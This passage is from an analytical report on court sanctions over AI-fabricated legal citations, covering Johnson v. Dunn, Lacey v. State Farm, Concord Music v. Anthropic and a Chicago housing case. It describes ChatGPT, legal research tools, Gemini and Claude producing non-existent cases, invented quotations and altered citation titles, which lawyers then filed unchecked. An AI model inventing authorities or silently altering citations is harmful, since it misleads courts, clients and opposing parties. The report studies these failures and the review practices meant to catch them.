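The policy itself was weak because it relied on the person using AI both to ask for permission and to check the results. When Reeves did neither, the rules on AI gave nobody else a reason to act, because neither Cranford nor Lunsford knew he had used it. Morgan had also been unaware of the AI use in *Wadsworth*.

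After the judge's order to show cause, Butler Snow announced a protocol that requires someone to review all the legal authority in any document before it goes to a court and confirm that each citation exists, is accurate and is relevant. This kind of rule is better because it applies whether or not anyone has admitted to using AI. Benjamin Watson, the general counsel, also told Manasco that the firm needed to make clear that junior lawyers who sign a filing must verify it, even if a senior lawyer sent it to them. That would reverse the habit in Lunsford's group. Junior lawyers would still have to check a supervisor's work, but this is easier to do when a written rule requires it.

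Artigliere instead argues that even the best policies are useless without personal accountability, and that layers of supervision fail when individuals neglect their part. This describes Reeves well, but it fits Cranford less well because he did what his group had long expected of him. The group had layers of supervision, but none of them included checking a partner's citations.

### The audit

After five false citations came to light, Butler Snow checked nine filings from three other cases before the hearing on May 21, and Lunsford spent about four hours going through emails and drafts. Manasco believed that Lunsford's account of his group's habits then alarmed the firm. It widened the search to every filing on which any of the five lawyers had appeared in Alabama's federal courts or the Eleventh Circuit since April 1, 2023, the day the lawyers on the case joined Butler Snow.

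In a supplemental response on June 2, the firm reported that its own lawyers had checked every citation in the 40 court dockets that contained any, and had found no further hallucinations. Butler Snow (2025) defined a hallucination as a citation to a source that did not exist, or one whose legal proposition AI appeared to have invented, as distinct from a likely human error. Applying the second part of this definition required some guesswork, and the lawyers doing it worked for a firm with a stake in the result.

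The outside review is therefore more valuable. Butler Snow hired another large firm, Morgan, Lewis & Bockius, to review the same 40 dockets using its own procedures. A team of 28 lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings. They found no fabricated citations and no real sources that failed to support the point they were cited for.

Butler Snow paid for this review, but the partner who led it was named and swore to the results. The review is good evidence that Reeves had not been filing citations from ChatGPT in Alabama's federal courts for months before anyone noticed. It does not cover the group's work elsewhere. For example, the Baltimore Banner reported that Maryland had hired Reeves and Lunsford to defend it in a case about conditions at a Baltimore jail.

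The clean result also helps explain why the group's working rule lasted. As long as the partners took their citations from Westlaw or old briefs, a junior lawyer who didn't check them suffered no consequences. After two years without a fabricated citation, the group had learned very little about whether it would catch one.

### How the judge assessed each lawyer

Manasco first had to find a legal basis for any penalty. Both papers were discovery motions, and Rule 11 exempts those. The committee that wrote the exemption in 1993 assumed that the discovery rules would deal with misconduct in such motions, but she found nothing in them that covered false statements of law. She called the gap an apparently unintended anomaly. Alabama's professional rule on candour did not clearly apply either, because it forbids only false statements that a lawyer makes knowingly. Butler Snow's lawyers had argued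 about the proper penalty under Rule 11 without mentioning the exemption.

That left the court's inherent authority, which lets judges discipline lawyers even where no specific rule applies. To use it, Manasco had to find that a lawyer had acted in bad faith, or so egregiously that it amounted to bad faith; simple recklessness was not enough.

She found Reeves's case easy to decide. Federal courts and his own firm had warned him repeatedly, yet he twice bypassed every control the firm had set up and verified none of the citations.

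Cranford's position was more sympathetic, since he had not known that Reeves used AI. Manasco held that this did not matter, because Cranford had signed and filed both motions and was responsible for their accuracy. She wrote that any reasonable investigation, even a spot check, would quickly have revealed the problem. This is plainly right for the first motion, because all four citations that Reeves had added were false and opening any one of them would have exposed the problem. The second motion contained only one false citation in some twenty pages, so a random spot check could have missed it, but checking what Reeves had added would have caught it. Manasco distinguished the false citations from typing errors, which she said happen despite a lawyer's best efforts, and from reasonable disagreement about what a case means.

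Lunsford had not used ChatGPT or filed anything. But he led the group, was responsible for the state's contracts, and was the only lawyer on the team with the deputy attorney general appointment that allowed him to represent Dunn. He had let Cranford put his name on both motions. Manasco stressed that he had not verified the authorities or asked anyone else to, in this case or as a general practice. She saw no sign that he would have acted differently in Cranford's place.

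Three hours after the order to show cause, Lunsford and Chism asked to be excused from the hearing, partly because Lunsford had to be in Georgia for another case. That case was not due to begin until 23 hours after the Alabama hearing, which would last no more than an hour. Lunsford conceded that, when the request was filed, he had not yet tried to find out how many citations were false. Butler Snow told the judge that the request should never have been filed and that the firm had not known about it. Manasco thought the request looked like an attempt to leave the problem for someone else to deal with.

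Chism's name was also on the first motion, and he hadn't read it either. Manasco released him because he was an associate with no supervisory role, he had only received copies of the drafts, and nothing indicated that he had let anyone use his signature. She released Potter too. So being named in a signature block was not enough for a sanction. She faulted Lunsford because he was in charge and had agreed to the use of his name.

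Manasco did not sanction the firm either. She found that it had acted reasonably to prevent this kind of misconduct and had responded thoroughly when it happened. The gap in Rule 11 probably helped Butler Snow, which had acknowledged that the rule would normally make the firm share responsibility. Under her inherent authority, Manasco considered only the firm's own conduct, and she saw no evidence of bad faith.

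### The case for leniency and the sanctions

In its first response, Butler Snow called the lawyers' behaviour unacceptable, said they had not meant to mislead anyone, and asked for penalties proportionate to the wrong and to each lawyer's role. Reeves asked the judge not to punish his colleagues for his mistake.

Butler Snow argued its case more fully in the supplemental response. It described an isolated event in which one lawyer had broken the firm's rules, and pointed to the two audits. It said the motions did not need much legal citation, as Manasco herself had remarked, that it had filed corrected versions, and that real cases supported the same legal propositions. The firm also pointed to the wide press coverage, citing *Mata*, where Castel had considered publicity when choosing a penalty. It quoted a New York decision from April 2025, according to which nearly all courts had imposed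 fines of between $1,500 and $15,000 for fake cases. Butler Snow asked for a modest sanction on itself and none on its client, and said it would not bill the state for any work the false citations had caused.

Reeves was working with Anil Mujumdar, a law school professor and one of Johnson's lawyers, to prepare a programme to teach law students about the risks of AI.

Manasco did not treat the corrected motions as a reason for a lighter sanction. It was "a stroke of pure luck" that real authorities existed, she wrote, and they did not make up for the time that Johnson's lawyers and the court had lost. A lighter sanction would also encourage lawyers who are already confident of their conclusion to use AI without checking it. That describes Reeves's conduct well, and a lawyer can be confident about the law and still cite a case that doesn't exist. She refused to count bad publicity as part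 of the punishment because she did not think courts should leave professional discipline to the media.

Nor did she think a fine would be enough. If fines and embarrassment worked, she reasoned, there would not be so many earlier cases to cite. All three lawyers received the same sanctions:

- a public reprimand, with a copy of the order to go to every lawyer in their firm and to the clients, opposing lawyers and judges in all their pending cases
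- disqualification from Johnson's case
- referral to the Alabama State Bar and any other authority that licensed them

Manasco also sent the order for publication in the *Federal Supplement*, where it appears at 792 F. Supp. 3d 1241, according to Legal AI Governance. She did not sanction Dunn, and she paused the case for thirty days so that new lawyers could prepare.

The firm had asked for nearly the opposite, a light penalty for itself and penalties for the lawyers that varied with their roles. But Manasco wrote that the two audits had persuaded her not to suspend the three lawyers from practising in her district. In May 2026, another judge in the same district was harsher with a lawyer who had cooperated less. FindLaw reports that the judge suspended H. Gregory Harp for six months over false quotations, after Harp had obscured the record and destroyed evidence.

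Some commentators thought Manasco had gone too far. EDRM's *Reasonable or Overreach?* (2025) argues that courts should distinguish reckless misconduct from honest mistakes, and questions harsh penalties for errors that do little substantive harm. The harm here was limited because Johnson's lawyers caught the citations within days, and the citations concerned the date of a deposition and the wording of some objections.

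The objection is strongest for Cranford. He had the least authority of the three and followed his group's normal practice, yet he got the same sanctions as the partner who broke the firm's rules. But he was the only one who handled both motions in their final form, and he had access to Westlaw and could have opened the four new cases in the first motion in a few minutes. A lighter penalty would have been easy to justify, but it is hard to see how he could have avoided one altogether. Manasco reasoned mainly from deterrence, which supports penalizing the lawyer who files the motion.

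### What happened afterwards

No appeal has been widely reported, nor has any ruling by the Alabama State Bar on the three referrals. The bar has since issued a formal opinion on AI. According to Law360's *Ala. State Bar Sets Guidance For Atty AI Use, Billing*, the bar encourages lawyers to use AI but warns them to be open with clients about it, so that they do not inflate their bills.

The state continued to retain Lunsford. At the hearing in May, a representative of the state's attorney general had expressed serious concern about the citations but called Lunsford the office's "counsel of choice". In August, two weeks after the sanctions, a committee of state legislators put on hold a $200,000 contract for him to defend the prison department in another lawsuit. Their reasons were the AI-generated citations and the length and cost of the prison litigation, according to Alabama Political Reporter's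 *Lawmakers hold contract for attorney sanctioned over AI-generated citations in prison case* (2025). The committee can delay a contract for up to 45 days but cannot cancel it, according to Alabama Daily News. When a legislator asked why the state was still retaining Lunsford, an official answered that he "did not have a lot of culpability with that".

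## Research passed between two firms: Lacey v. State Farm

In *Lacey v. State Farm General Insurance* (2025), a lawyer at one firm collected false citations with AI tools and a lawyer at another firm wrote them into a brief. Both firms could have checked the citations, but each left that to the other. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, by contrast, the false citations stayed within one firm, Butler Snow, until Cranford filed them.

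The client was Jackie Lacey, a former Los Angeles District Attorney. Her dispute with State Farm began with a 2020 incident in which her husband held a gun in the doorway of their home, according to Sawicki (2025), in *Ex-LA DA's Atty's AI Use 'Affirmatively Misled' Special Master*. State Farm first denied coverage for the resulting claim, then accepted it with reservations. Lacey accused the company of bad faith, and her lawyers wanted to read its claims adjusters' internal notes. State Farm withheld some of the notes as privileged, meaning confidential communications with lawyers. The federal court in Los Angeles had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master to handle part of the case on its behalf.

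K&L Gates had about 1,700 lawyers and Ellis George about 45, according to the law professor Eugene Volokh in the AI Incident Database. The two firms shared the case because a lawyer had moved from Ellis George to K&L Gates earlier in the dispute. Three members of the team later gave sworn accounts, which Wilner said he had no reason to doubt. They were Trent Copeland, the most senior, who was a partner at Ellis George; Ryan Keech, a partner at K&L Gates; and Keian Vahedy, a K&L Gates associate who had once worked at Ellis George.

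### From outline to brief

On Monday, April 7, 2025, Wilner held a hearing and asked both sides for a short extra brief on whether he should read some of the disputed documents in private to decide if they were privileged. Keech told Vahedy what he thought the brief should contain, and Vahedy offered to write it.

Copeland was preparing for a different trial, due to start the following Monday. On April 9 he emailed Keech and Vahedy some notes and a bullet-point outline of the arguments with case citations, and he forwarded the outline again the next day. He had done the research with Westlaw's AI tool and CoCounsel, which his firm had recently trained him to use, and briefly with Google's Gemini. He did not mention this in his emails, and nobody at K&L Gates asked where the citations came from.

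Vahedy did his own research on Westlaw, without AI. He checked that each case he found was still valid and supported the point he cited it for. He did not check the cases in Copeland's outline, because he believed someone had already cite-checked them. On Friday afternoon he sent a draft to Copeland and to an Ellis George associate named Carpenter, and copied Keech.

Keech read the draft on Saturday morning. He commented on whether the request to Wilner was narrow enough and whether the brief used good factual examples, but he did not check the citations. Copeland also added comments, and Vahedy and Carpenter spent the day revising. Vahedy sent out a new version late on Sunday morning. Early that afternoon, Copeland approved it and said his firm would finalize and file the brief. Keech made one more suggestion, about the introduction. He later swore that he had "presumed, but did not specifically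 confirm" that Ellis George would check the citations before filing.

### Each firm expected the other to check

Ellis George told Wilner that Copeland was not the main drafter and had assumed that the people drafting the brief would check its cases. Vahedy, who was drafting it, thought Copeland's cases had been checked before they reached him. Keech thought Ellis George would check the cases at the end. Wilner concluded that apparently nobody at either firm had reviewed the outline's research before the filing. Carpenter gave no sworn account, so it is unclear what she thought her task was.

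Vahedy's part is the most instructive because he was already checking cases on Westlaw. Checking all 27 legal citations in the brief would have taken about two and a quarter hours, at five minutes each. He did not check them all because he respected their source. He swore that he knew from his time at Ellis George how high the firm's standards were, and Keech swore that he had not doubted the citations for much the same reason.

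The two firms may also have understood the outline differently. Ellis George said Copeland had told his colleagues that his notes were "not intended to be a guide". In his declaration, Copeland said he had wanted to give them "a general roadmap". A drafter will probably follow a roadmap from the senior lawyer. If Copeland meant the notes only as a list of ideas, the finished citations, with quotations and page numbers, suggested otherwise.

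Copeland could most easily have prevented the problem. He swore that he had already read the California State Bar's guidance on AI and understood that he had to double-check his sources. He was still not sure whether one of the tools had made the errors or he had copied something down wrong. Copying mistakes cannot explain much, because a tired lawyer might get a page number wrong but would hardly invent a California decision and a quotation from it by accident.

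Ellis George argued in his favour that he had used AI tools designed for lawyers, but did not mention Gemini. Such tools do make fewer errors. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a study of how AI systems handle missing legal authority, cites an evaluation in which commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, and a separate study in which general-purpose models did so at least 58% of the time. Even a 17% rate is far too high for a lawyer to send the results on unchecked.

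K&L Gates was stricter about AI than most firms in these cases, blocking its lawyers' access to generative AI tools, including CoCounsel, until they had completed training on the specific tool. Neither Keech nor Vahedy had access, and Vahedy swore that he had never used AI for legal research. As far as anyone knows, no K&L Gates lawyer on the brief used AI. But the block did not stop AI output from arriving by email from another firm. It may even have made the lawyers less likely to suspect such text, since people who never see AI output at work have little reason to wonder whether they are reading it.

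Asking Copeland how he found the cases would probably have helped, because he readily admitted using AI once Wilner demanded an explanation. Looking up the cases would have been better, because it would also have exposed human errors.

Lawyers outside large firms also receive research from others. In the same month as Wilner's order, The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucination Stemming from Contract Lawyer's Research* (2025) described another filing whose false citations came from a lawyer hired to do the research.

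### The first warning

Ellis George submitted the brief with Copeland's electronic signature at about noon on Monday, April 14, the day Copeland's trial was due to start. The firm was struggling with the formatting and with the online filing system of JAMS, the private company that handled filings for Wilner. Copeland's assistant noticed that the team had been working from several different drafts, and the lawyers later realised that nobody had thoroughly checked any of them.

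Wilner read the brief that afternoon and looked up some of its authorities on Westlaw. He opened *National Steel Products v. Superior Court*, a 1985 decision, but could not find the long quotation that the brief attributed to it. He then searched for *Booth v. Allstate*, first by its citation and then by the parties' names, and found no such case. At 4:06 p.m. he emailed the lawyers, mainly to arrange another hearing, and also asked them to check those two citations because he could not locate them.

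At about the same time, Ellis George filed a second version. An assistant described the change as cosmetic and said it involved moving some screenshots. But the invented *National Steel* quotation now had a string of random letters near its end. Copeland blamed a typing error and a glitch during the upload, and Wilner did not think it mattered much.

The third version arrived at about 6 p.m., less than two hours after Wilner's email. Copeland had sent his colleagues replacements for the two citations, and Vahedy had confirmed that the new wording was accurate. Vahedy then told Wilner by email that the two references had been "inadvertently included" and that the team had dealt with them. He did not mention AI, and according to the sworn accounts, he still did not know it had been used.

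The third version of the brief still contained about half a dozen AI errors, by Wilner's later count. They apparently included a second non-existent case, *Davis v. City of Santa Ana*, which his email had not mentioned.

Keech's declaration most clearly explains why the warning did not lead to a full check. He wrote that it was obvious by then that any cite-check had had problems, but he was confident that the errors were limited to the two Wilner had found and had most likely come from the trouble with formatting and filing. That trouble was real, and Keech had heard about it at noon, so he already had an innocent explanation when the email arrived. But the explanation did not fit the facts. A filing problem can result in the wrong draft being uploaded or a screenshot being moved, but it can't explain a quotation that a court never wrote. Even if the wrong draft was filed, somebody had put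 a non-existent case into it.

Wilner's email also made it easy to respond narrowly, because it named two citations and the lawyers fixed only those. Keech and Vahedy did not know that the two had anything in common. Copeland knew where his outline had come from, and a non-existent case from an AI tool is a strong reason to suspect everything else the tool produced. None of the declarations indicates that he told the others that afternoon.

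The brief had cited *Booth* for the statement that California courts are especially skeptical of broad privilege claims in cases about insurers' bad faith. The third version kept the statement but replaced *Booth* with *State Farm v. Lee*, a decision of the Arizona Supreme Court. Wilner acknowledged that the Arizona court might have relied partly on California law, but an Arizona decision is odd support for a claim about what California courts do. If the lawyers had started again from the cases, instead of looking for a new citation for the same sentence, they might have noticed that they had no California authority for it.

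### What the full check found

Wilner did not accept the explanation. The next day he issued an order to show cause. He wanted to know who was responsible for the errors and whether anyone had used AI. He also required either Copeland or Keech to personally review every citation and quotation in the original brief. All three lawyers did so, and on April 18 they swore to nearly identical lists of corrections.

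| Problem | Citations |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | *Booth v. Allstate*; *Davis v. City of Santa Ana* |
| The case is real but the quotation is not | *Aetna v. Superior Court*; *Lipton v. Superior Court*; *National Steel v. Superior Court*; *Zurich American v. Superior Court* |
| The case is real but the brief put quotation marks around words that were not a quotation | *Costco*; *People v. Superior Court* |
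| Only the page number is wrong | *Nei v. Travelers*; *Wellpoint v. Superior Court* |

That makes ten citations, though Wilner put the total at approximately nine out of 27. He considered wrong page numbers among the less serious errors. Excluding those errors, more than a quarter of the brief's citations still contained an invented case or a quotation the court had not written.

The corrections had errors too. The third version of the brief replaced the invented *National Steel* quotation with a real sentence, to the effect that courts construe privilege strictly because it can hide facts needed for a just decision. That sentence is on page 483 of *National Steel Products Co. v. Superior Court* (Morris, 1985), but the revised brief gave page 489. Wilner pointed out the correct page in his order of April 15, yet three days later all three lawyers swore that the page should be 477.

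They also cited a real Ohio case, *Boone v. Vanliner*, to support the point that the brief had taken from *Booth*. All three gave its volume number as 9 instead of 91, the number in the heading of the Ohio Supreme Court's *Boone v. Vanliner Ins. Co* (2001). In describing Wilner's email, Keech and Vahedy both wrote "Boone" instead of *Booth* as the case he had asked about.

These are small slips, but three people checking independently would be unlikely to make the same ones. Copeland said he had compared his findings with his colleagues', and the wording suggests they worked from a shared list. Even under oath and facing possible sanctions, they left mistakes that anyone could have found by opening the source. But they did find both non-existent cases, which the April 14 check had missed.

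### Familiar law and false sources

*Booth* supposedly contained the sentence "An insurer cannot assert privilege to shield evidence of bad faith." Lawyers who sue insurers often hear arguments like that. When the three lawyers admitted that *Booth* did not exist, each added that other courts had reached the same result or that the proposition was correct. Wilner observed that the false material did not misstate the law by much.

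The false citations were attached to familiar rules, which helps explain why nobody on the team was suspicious. Experienced readers test a brief partly by asking whether its legal statements sound right, and these did. A case that supposedly allowed insurers to hide anything they liked would have stood out at once.

The second example shows why the test is unreliable. The brief quoted *Aetna*, a 1984 California decision, as holding that a party may not use privilege "as both a sword and a shield" when the evidence is directly at issue. The image is familiar to litigators, and Morris quoted a version of it in the real *National Steel* opinion, which concerned an engineer's report on a metal building, not insurers' claims files. The three lawyers conceded in their declarations that the *Aetna* quotation was false or inaccurate but said the proposition was correct or generally correct.

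The real *Aetna Casualty & Surety Co. v. Superior Court* (Kline, 1984) is about a homeowner, Jan Pietrzak, whose house in Marin County was destroyed by a mudslide. His insurer hired a law firm to investigate the claim and then went to court to establish that the policy did not cover the damage. Pietrzak accused the insurer of bad faith and asked for the law firm's files. He argued that his accusation had put the insurer's state of mind at issue, so the privilege no longer applied. On the page that Lacey's brief cited, Kline called this argument "palpably untenable". If it were accepted, an insured person could cancel an insurer's privilege by suing it for bad faith.

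The saying about swords and shields holds when the party holding the privilege relies on its lawyers' advice to defend itself, but Kline found that Aetna had not done so. Lacey's lawyers could still have distinguished the case, since many of the notes they wanted did not involve a lawyer. Instead, they cited it as support even though a large part of it went against them, and none of the three mentioned this in the declarations. They had recognised the principle but apparently did not check whether the court in that case had applied it.

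The brief misquoted another real case, *Zurich American*, which may have been just as awkward. *California Court of Appeal upholds insurer's attorney-client privilege* (Ruby, 2007) summarized what appears to be the same decision. The appeals court told a trial judge to withdraw an order that would have made an insurer hand over hundreds of pages from its files.

The support for *Booth*'s proposition was also weaker than the lawyers thought. They cited decisions from New York and Ohio, but the dispute was about privilege in California. In *Boone*, the Ohio Supreme Court had let insured people see communications about coverage between an insurer and its lawyers, if they were written before the insurer denied coverage. In February 2026 the same court held by five votes to two, in an opinion by DeWine (2026), that a 2007 change to Ohio's privilege statute had superseded *Boone*, as Fagnilli (2026)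 reports in *Ohio Supreme Court Clarifies Rule on Attorney Client Privilege*. Lacey's lawyers could not have known in 2025 how the court would rule, but the proposition depends so heavily on the state, the date and the type of document that a lawyer cannot safely confirm it from memory.

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) makes the same point about testing AI systems. It proposes judging each legal claim by whether the cited authority supports it in the right jurisdiction, on the right date and at the right stage of a case. That standard would suit the people in *Lacey* too. The *Aetna* citation would have failed it even with a genuine quotation about swords and shields if the quotation had come from a passage that the court went on to reject.

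Wilner's reaction is further evidence that legal knowledge was not enough to spot the false citations. He had been a judge, and he already knew this privilege dispute well. Yet he wrote that the false authorities had "persuaded (or at least intrigued)" him, and that he looked them up to learn more. That was how he found the problem, and he would presumably have missed it if he had relied on how the cases sounded. He had come close to citing them in his own order, which frightened him.

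Avianca's lawyers had exposed the fabricated cases in *Mata*, and Johnson's lawyers those in Alabama. But Wilner had told both sides to file at the same time and had not allowed replies, so State Farm's lawyers, who had the most to gain from checking the citations, had no occasion to answer the brief. Lacey's lawyers argued that this made the errors harmless to State Farm.

### Sanctions for the firms

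Lacey's lawyers asked Wilner to show restraint. They said they had not acted in bad faith, had admitted everything after his order, and had argued for sound legal principles. They also said that striking the brief would punish the client for her lawyers' mistake. They agreed to pay for the time Wilner had spent on the problem.

K&L Gates argued separately that it deserved no sanction because it had not used AI, signed the brief or filed it, and had no reason to doubt a trusted co-counsel. It cited *Braun*, the New York decision that Castel had discussed in *Mata*. The comparison is weak because the lawyer who escaped sanctions in *Braun* had relied on a client's sworn statement about a fact, while K&L Gates had relied on citations that Vahedy could have looked up on Westlaw. The firm was also directly involved, since Vahedy had written the draft and assured Wilner that the problem was solved.

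Wilner ruled on May 5 that the lawyers had collectively acted in a way that was "tantamount to bad faith". As in *Johnson v. Dunn*, recklessness alone was not enough without something more, such as an improper purpose. He found that purpose in the lawyers' attempt to influence his analysis of the privilege dispute. Every brief tries to influence the judge, so this reasoning works only if the lawyers were reckless about using false material to do it. That is easier to accept for the third version, which they filed after a warning, than for the first. Wilner faulted the lawyers for not disclosing their use of AI, not checking the citations, and resubmitting the brief, which he called perhaps the most egregious.

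Wilner struck all versions of the brief and refused the discovery Lacey had sought, so she lost the dispute without a decision on the merits of her argument. He also ordered the two firms to pay $31,100, with each liable for the full amount. Of this, $26,100 covered his fees for dealing with the false citations, and the other $5,000 went towards State Farm's legal costs, which were nearly $25,000. Lacey did not have to pay any of it. Wilner acknowledged that she was not at fault but would bear the consequences of losing the motion. He thought this would deter other lawyers more effectively.

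Wilner did not penalize any individual lawyer. He called the episode a "collective debacle" and described the lawyers' admissions as full, fair and sincere. Copeland said the exposure alone would stop him and his colleagues from doing it again. Wilner agreed but thought other lawyers needed a stronger warning. He declined to "name-and-shame" everyone involved, though he attached the declarations, which included all their names, to the public order.

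This was the opposite of the outcome in *Johnson v. Dunn*, where the judge sanctioned three lawyers and spared their firm. The collective approach suits *Lacey* because the research went unchecked as it passed between two firms, and the firms are in the best position to prevent that. It is more generous to Copeland, who knew that he had used AI and had to verify the results, and who signed the brief. In the ABA Journal's *Sanctions imposed for 'collective debacle' involving AI hallucinations and 2 firms*, Volokh concluded that all firms, "however large and respected", must have their submissions thoroughly checked.

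California's State Bar updated its practical guidance on AI on May 14, 2026, and amendments to its professional rules were moving towards approval, according to Lincoln Law School's *Lincoln Law Master Workshop Packet* (2026). *Commit or Abstain?* describes one proposal that would require lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. A Texas proposal would have the signer of a filing represent that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. Copeland already knew that he should verify his sources, so a clearer rule might not have changed what he did on April 9, though it might have led him to ask which of his colleagues had opened the cases before he approved the brief for filing on April 13.

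## Reviews that were carried out and missed the error

Nobody at either firm opened the cases in Copeland's outline before Ellis George filed the *Lacey* brief. About two weeks later, in another California court, lawyers from Latham & Watkins filed an expert declaration with a false citation, even though, by the firm's account, several people had read the source. Cases like Latham's show more directly how well human checking works than cases in which nobody checked.

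### Checking the link but not the title

In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, music publishers sued Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, over its alleged use of their song lyrics. The court had decided that Anthropic could hand over a statistically significant sample of Claude's prompts and outputs, and by spring 2025 the two sides were arguing about how large it had to be. The publishers wanted 25 million records and Anthropic offered 1 million, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen strikes part of Anthropic’s Olivia Chen’s declaration* (2025).

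Anthropic supported its position with a declaration by Olivia Chen, one of its data scientists, who has a master's degree in statistics. She proposed a 25% relative margin of error. If one record in 10,000 involved song lyrics, for example, the estimate would have to fall between 0.75 and 1.25 in 10,000.

Dukanovic, an associate on the case, gave Latham's account under oath in *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025). A colleague had searched Google for extra support for Chen's opinion and found an article by Owen McGrath and Kevin Burke in *The American Statistician* on margins of error for rare events. Dukanovic gave Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted legal citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link, but the wrong title and authors.

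| Part of the citation | As filed | What the reviewers did |
|---|---|---|
| Link | Right | Clicked on it and read the article |
| Volume and pages | Right | Corrected them |
| Title | Wrong | Did not notice |
| Authors | Wrong | Did not notice |

The second row is the strangest, because whoever corrected the volume and page numbers must have compared part of the footnote with the article or a listing of it, where the title and authors would normally appear too. Perhaps the reviewers checked the numbers because errors in numbers are common. They may not have compared the title word by word because it fit the subject and they already had the right article on the screen.

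The link also let reviewers find the article without using its title. They clicked it, reached a real paper in the right journal, and thought it supported Chen's statement, so the check must have seemed successful. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Seemingly Nonexistent Citation in Anthropic Expert's Declaration* (2025) describes a reader who started from the title instead. That reader found no other reference on Google to an article by that name, and the article did not seem to exist at the address in the footnote either. According to Dukanovic, the address was correct, so the reader may have reached the same page as the reviewers and taken its different title as a sign that the cited article did not exist.

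The review missed two smaller errors that were also introduced during formatting. A source called *Computing Necessary Sample Size* had become *Sample Size Estimation*, and the company Windward Environmental had become "Lower Windward Environmental". Dukanovic swore that Chen had reviewed every cited source before the filing and had read the McGrath and Burke article again before the hearing. If so, Chen also failed to notice that the article's title and authors were different from those in the citation. Chen gave no public account.

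The publishers replied that this was still fabrication, because no article with that title and those authors existed. Concord Music Group's *Publishers’ Response to Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025) objects that a lawyer's second-hand statements could not show how Chen had prepared her analysis or whether she had used Claude herself. The publishers also asked how Claude could have ignored the details of an article it had been given. Dukanovic did not say whether Claude had opened the link. If it had not, it would have had to guess the title and authors, which would explain why they were wrong.

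The publishers also disputed that the article supported Chen. McGrath and Burke suggest a relative margin between 10% and 50%, while Anthropic had told the court that 25% was "widely accepted for extremely rare events". The choice within that range makes a big difference. At the usual 95% confidence level, the sample needed for a rare event is roughly 3.84 / (p × m²), where p is how often the event occurs and m is the relative margin. For an event that occurs once in 10,000 records:

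- a 50% margin needs about 154,000 records
- a 25% margin needs about 614,000
- a 10% margin needs about 3.8 million

A recommended range of 10% to 50% is decent support for calling 25% reasonable, but it does not show that statisticians have settled on 25%. So the reviewers may have been too generous even in judging whether the source supported the sentence, which they did check.

At the hearing on May 13, Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen refused to let the publishers question Chen but called the matter "a very serious and grave issue", Fortune (2025) reported. In her order ten days later, she considered it somewhat less grave because the article was real and a person had found it. She still called the citation "a plain and simple AI hallucination" and wrote that it was unclear how a complete change of title could have survived a manual check. Libertarian Guide's *Judge Strikes Part of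 Anthropic (Claude.AI) Expert’s Declaration* reprints much of the order.

Her doubt is understandable, but Dukanovic's account is plausible. If Dukanovic described the corrected volume and page numbers accurately, they are evidence that someone checked part of the citation. The account is also embarrassing for the firm, since admitting that the lawyers had the article open makes the mistake look worse.

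Van Keulen struck the paragraph of Chen's declaration that relied on the footnote. She said the error also undermined the credibility of the whole declaration, which was a factor in her decision on the sample. She noted that no one had certified, as the district judge's standing order required, that lead trial counsel had personally verified the content. She set the sample at 5 million records, much closer to Anthropic's figure than to the publishers', so the false citation may not have harmed Anthropic's position very much.

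### Errors introduced while formatting

A language model asked to reformat a citation writes it out again and can change any part of it. A lawyer who would never ask a chatbot for cases may still ask one to tidy a footnote, because formatting seems clerical. The lawyer is then checking a new citation, even though a colleague has already found and read the source.

Editing the surrounding text carries a similar risk. An associate at the law firm Buchalter used AI for what the associate called "wordsmithing" on a filing about legal fees in an Oregon trademark case. Judge Michael Simon found that one cited case was "totally fake" and another was "almost real", because a case of that name existed but was from a state court, not a federal one. According to ABA Journal's *Buchalter escapes sanctions after associate who used AI for 'wordsmithing' takes blame*, Simon imposed no formal sanctions after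 the associate took responsibility and the firm promised to educate its lawyers.

A lawyer can avoid most of these errors by copying the title and authors from the source itself. When AI has edited a whole document, comparing it with the previous draft shows which citations have changed. Neither precaution requires legal knowledge, and both take much less time than rereading the sources.

### Checking the facts but not the law

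More people reviewed the motion in *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority*. In January 2025 a jury awarded $24 million for brain damage that two children had suffered from lead paint in an apartment the housing authority owned. Goldberg Segalla, a firm of about 440 attorneys, represented the authority. In March its lawyers asked Judge Thomas Cushing to set the verdict aside, citing *Mack v. Anderson*, a non-existent case in which the Illinois Supreme Court had supposedly allowed evidence of other sources of contamination.

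*Mack* concerned the main dispute over evidence at the trial. Cushing had barred the authority's lawyers from suggesting that the lead came from another source, such as soil or paint on train supports, unless an expert connected that source to the children. The lawyers had kept suggesting other sources in front of the jury anyway.

The Circuit Court of Cook County's *Order* (2025) names the people who handled the motion. Danielle Malaty, a partner licensed for eleven years, used ChatGPT for research and drafting and did not check the cases. She sent her work to Daniel Woods. William O'Connell, who co-led the firm's appellate group, headed the team preparing the motion, and Larry Mason, the lead trial lawyer, signed it. The housing authority's own lawyers also reviewed the draft, according to a Chicago Tribune report quoted in Above the Law's *Partner Who Wrote About AI Ethics, Fired For Citing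 Fake AI Cases*.

Mason told Cushing that he had checked the brief for typing errors and for the accuracy of its account of the trial, and that nobody had expected him to "cite check over 58 cases". He left the law to O'Connell. He had also avoided the cases on other sources of lead because he had lost that argument so often.

Mason had tried the case, so it made sense for him to check the facts. But Cushing found that the motion misrepresented what the plaintiffs' lawyer had said at trial, and the transcripts easily disproved the motion's account. Mason's review therefore missed factual errors as well as the legal errors he wasn't checking for.

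The *Mack* citation also had visible problems. The motion called it a Supreme Court decision, but "441 Ill. App. 3d" and "3rd Dist." are how lawyers cite the Illinois Appellate Court. A 2021 decision would also normally have the newer style of citation that Cushing's order uses for a real case, 2018 IL App (5th) 170148. An appellate specialist could have noticed both problems without looking up the case. But Cushing did not record what O'Connell or Woods looked at. They may have read the draft closely and missed the clues, or concentrated on the argument and left the citations to Malaty.

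Malaty said she had understood that her work would go through several layers of review, and Mason said he relied on O'Connell's expertise. Extra reviewers can weaken a check in this way if each does less because the others are there.

Cushing accepted that it was implausible to expect Mason to read every case his partners had cited, but he thought it equally implausible that a reasonable inquiry could leave out a newly discovered, favourable case on the central dispute. Reading cases that would win the argument before those that support routine points is a good rule for a senior lawyer with limited time. Following it would have exposed *Mack* but not most of the other errors.

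### The second look at the Chicago filings

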